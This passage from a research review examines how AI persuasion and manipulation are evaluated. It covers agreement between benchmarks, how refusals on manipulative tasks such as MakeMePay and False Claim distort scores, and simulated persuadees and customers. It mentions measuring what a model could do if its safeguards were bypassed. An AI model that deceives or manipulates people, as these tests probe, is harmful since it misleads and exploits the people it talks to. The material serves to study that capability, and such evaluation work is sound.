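Eight of the tests were reliable, meaning that two random halves of a test's items ranked the models similarly (correlations of 0.82 to 0.99). Mislead Debate reached only 0.74, apparently in part because a length limit cut the arguments short. Among the eight reliable tests, the average Spearman correlation between two tests was 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. Correcting for the remaining noise raises the average only to 0.29. With fifteen models, the average is uncertain (interval 0.00 to 0.50), but even 0.50 would be low for tests of the same ability.

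The tests agreed mostly about weak models, which nearly all of them ranked near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was 0.00. We'd expect some drop because similar models are harder to rank, but these are the models regulators and developers most want to compare.

The choice of judge or persuadee seems to matter less than the choice of task. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated three tests with a Claude model as the judge, and the new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.73 or higher. When they used the same model as the persuadee in two tests, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.83.

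The five tests that mostly call for honest persuasion agreed fairly well with one another, at 0.56 on average. The three reliable tests of manipulation (MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim) showed almost no agreement with one another (0.03) or with the rest (0.06). Dementaviciute and colleagues consider this split only suggestive, because they tried eighteen ways of grouping eight tests and none remained significant after correction. Benign Request is also borderline, since it offers the model a list of manipulative tactics.

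General capability explains part of the agreement between tests. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat falls from 0.56 to −0.01 when we remove the part of each ranking that capability predicts. These two tests apparently agree because capable models do better at both, rather than because the tests share anything specific to persuasion. Across all eight tests, removing capability lowers the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

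### Unwilling or unable

Some models refused to do the manipulative tasks. Claude-Fable-5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every attempt at MakeMePay. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as 0, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody. The score is then roughly a product:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempting

False Claim shows what this does to a ranking. GPT-5.6-Sol hardly ever refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of arguing for it. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time. If its corrections never misled the persuadee, its score would be 0.36 × 0.91, or about 33%. A model that attempts 88% of the tasks and succeeds in 63% of those attempts would score 55%, although it is much less persuasive when it tries. (The most willing model declined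 12% of the time, and 63% was the median success rate.)

A low score can therefore mean that a model can't manipulate people or that it refuses to. If it refuses, a score of zero is a reasonable measure of how the released model responds when someone asks it to deceive, but a misleading measure of what it could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

Leaving out refusals raised the average correlation between the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.34, so by this measure refusals had lowered agreement by about a quarter. This estimate counts only open refusals. When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored the False Claim test only on paragraphs that argued for the claim, its average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

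If evaluators leave refusals out, however, a model that refuses everything gets no score, and a model that refuses only the worst requests is judged on milder ones, which may be easier or harder. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success. Developers can also test a model before its final safety training, which comes closer to measuring ability alone.

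### Giving the persuadee a past

In 2026, several groups tried to make simulated persuadees respond more like people. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) gave each persuadee a profile with personality traits and a way of speaking. For debates, they built the profiles from data on people who had posted on Change My View, a Reddit forum where posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. DeepSeek-v3.2 served as both persuadee and judge.

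On real conversations from the forum, the judge scored a reply that had earned a delta higher than one that hadn't 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is probably an easy task, because the poster's last message often reveals whether the argument worked. When Han and colleagues replaced that message with one written by the simulated persuadee, the figure fell to 66.9% with a profile and 60.5% without one. Even with a profile, the simulated poster was a poor guide to whether the real one had changed their mind.

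They also had five people hold 50 conversations with one persuader, then had simulated versions of those people talk to the same persuader. The judge's scores for persuasive effect were similar on average (4.94 out of 9 with people, 4.77 with the simulations) and had a correlation of 0.45. With 50 conversations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65. The model judge gave both sets of scores, so they don't show whether the five people changed their minds.

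In *A Thousand Faces*, personas also include the experiences behind an opinion. Two people may both find camping exhausting, one because the tent leaked and the other because they did all the shopping, driving and cooking. Suggesting a better tent would address only the first person's objection. The dataset has 1,000 such personas on 200 topics.

These persuadees are much harder to persuade. With DeepSeek as the persuader, persuadee and judge, the best method succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 89% to 100% on three older datasets. But being harder to persuade doesn't necessarily make them more realistic, and the rule for success is strict, since the persuadee must accept explicitly and with no unmet conditions. The success rate also depends heavily on which model plays the persuadee and judge. When DeepSeek wrote the simplest kind of persuasive message, the rate was 25% with GPT-5 nano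 in both roles and 5% with Qwen3.6.

Besides reporting ratings by three students, the study compares the personas with real people from Persuasion for Good. People seldom spell out their beliefs and desires in conversation. GPT-5.4 rated how fully speakers did so, giving the real people 4.0 out of 10, the new personas 5.0, and the personas in CToMPersu, an older dataset, 5.6. The new personas therefore talk somewhat more like people than the older ones do, but no one has yet tested whether they change their minds for the same reasons people do.

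Moore and colleagues compared changes of belief. Their simulated persuadee has a small network of related beliefs, each with a probability. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention span supports the belief that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate claims, and a program treats each claim as evidence and updates the probabilities. The model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

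A model judge rated how human these persuadees seemed at 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for an ordinary prompted model. The large advantage over the ordinary model almost disappeared in a more direct check, which matched simulations with people who had started from similar beliefs and measured how far apart their final beliefs were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the ordinary model. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result because it covers 76 people and one topic.

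Moore and colleagues found a clearer difference with a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The ordinary model's belief moved further in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, repetition moved it by 0.89 and GPT-5's arguments by 0.003. When they ranked six persuaders, the repetitive one came second with the ordinary model as the persuadee and last with the belief network. They didn't test it on people, but it seems very unlikely that it would come second with them.

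### Customers who keep listening

Simulated partners also tend to be too cooperative. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, were less often frustrated and rated the agents more favourably. The agents also succeeded more often with them. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers.

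These people were acting out goals researchers had given them. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, instead used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents on a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the beginning of a conversation and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by the same method.

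Among customers who never bought anything, real ones showed resistance in 25% of their messages and simulated ones in 14%. For example, a simulated parent asked "How much?" at a point where the real one wrote "Busy". The difference was largest after a sales pitch, when real customers seemed to be considering the offer 45% of the time and simulated ones 75%. A developer who tested only on simulated customers would think pitching works much better than it does.

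Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient almost removed the average error, but it still made eventual non-buyers slightly too keen and now made eventual buyers too reluctant. Chen concludes that better instructions can't solve the problem. This seems too pessimistic. Half a conversation doesn't reveal everything that affects a person's next messages and whether they end up paying, so even a perfect simulator would make non-buyers a little too keen and buyers a little too reluctant. The simulator's average error without these instructions is better evidence of compliance than the gap between its errors for buyers and non-buyers.

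Compliance also varies between models. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares real and simulated replies to an assistant that challenges the user's opinion. The main GPT simulator adjusted its pushback far less than real users did and tended to repeat its request instead. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to matching real users.

### What the models save, and what they miss

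Using language models costs less than hiring people. Nozue and colleagues' best agent cost about half a cent per turn, or roughly 9 dollars for its side of 300 conversations. The comparison of datasets in *A Thousand Faces* used 58,023 dialogues, too many for a laboratory to afford to hold with people. Model judges can also do some tasks at least as well as hired readers, as GPT-4 did when matching users' ratings of chatbots.

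Researchers can also reset a simulated persuadee to exactly the same beliefs before each persuader, which they can't do with a person who has already heard other arguments. Some tests would be wrong to run on people but are acceptable in simulation because no one loses real money, such as counting how often a con artist gets GPT-4.1-mini to hand over money.

If the persuader, the persuadee and the judge come from one model family, they may share the same mistakes, and an argument may succeed with both the persuadee and the judge but fail to persuade people. Dementaviciute and colleagues reduced this risk by using a persuadee and a judge that weren't among the fifteen models they tested, although the company that made both also made two of the tested models. Repeating a test with another company's models also helps, but models from different companies may all tend to be agreeable.

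A simulated partner also has nothing at stake. Researchers can write a tight budget into a persona, and the model may mention it in every reply, but it loses no money by agreeing to donate or, as a simulated buyer, to pay 38 dollars for a tyre kit.
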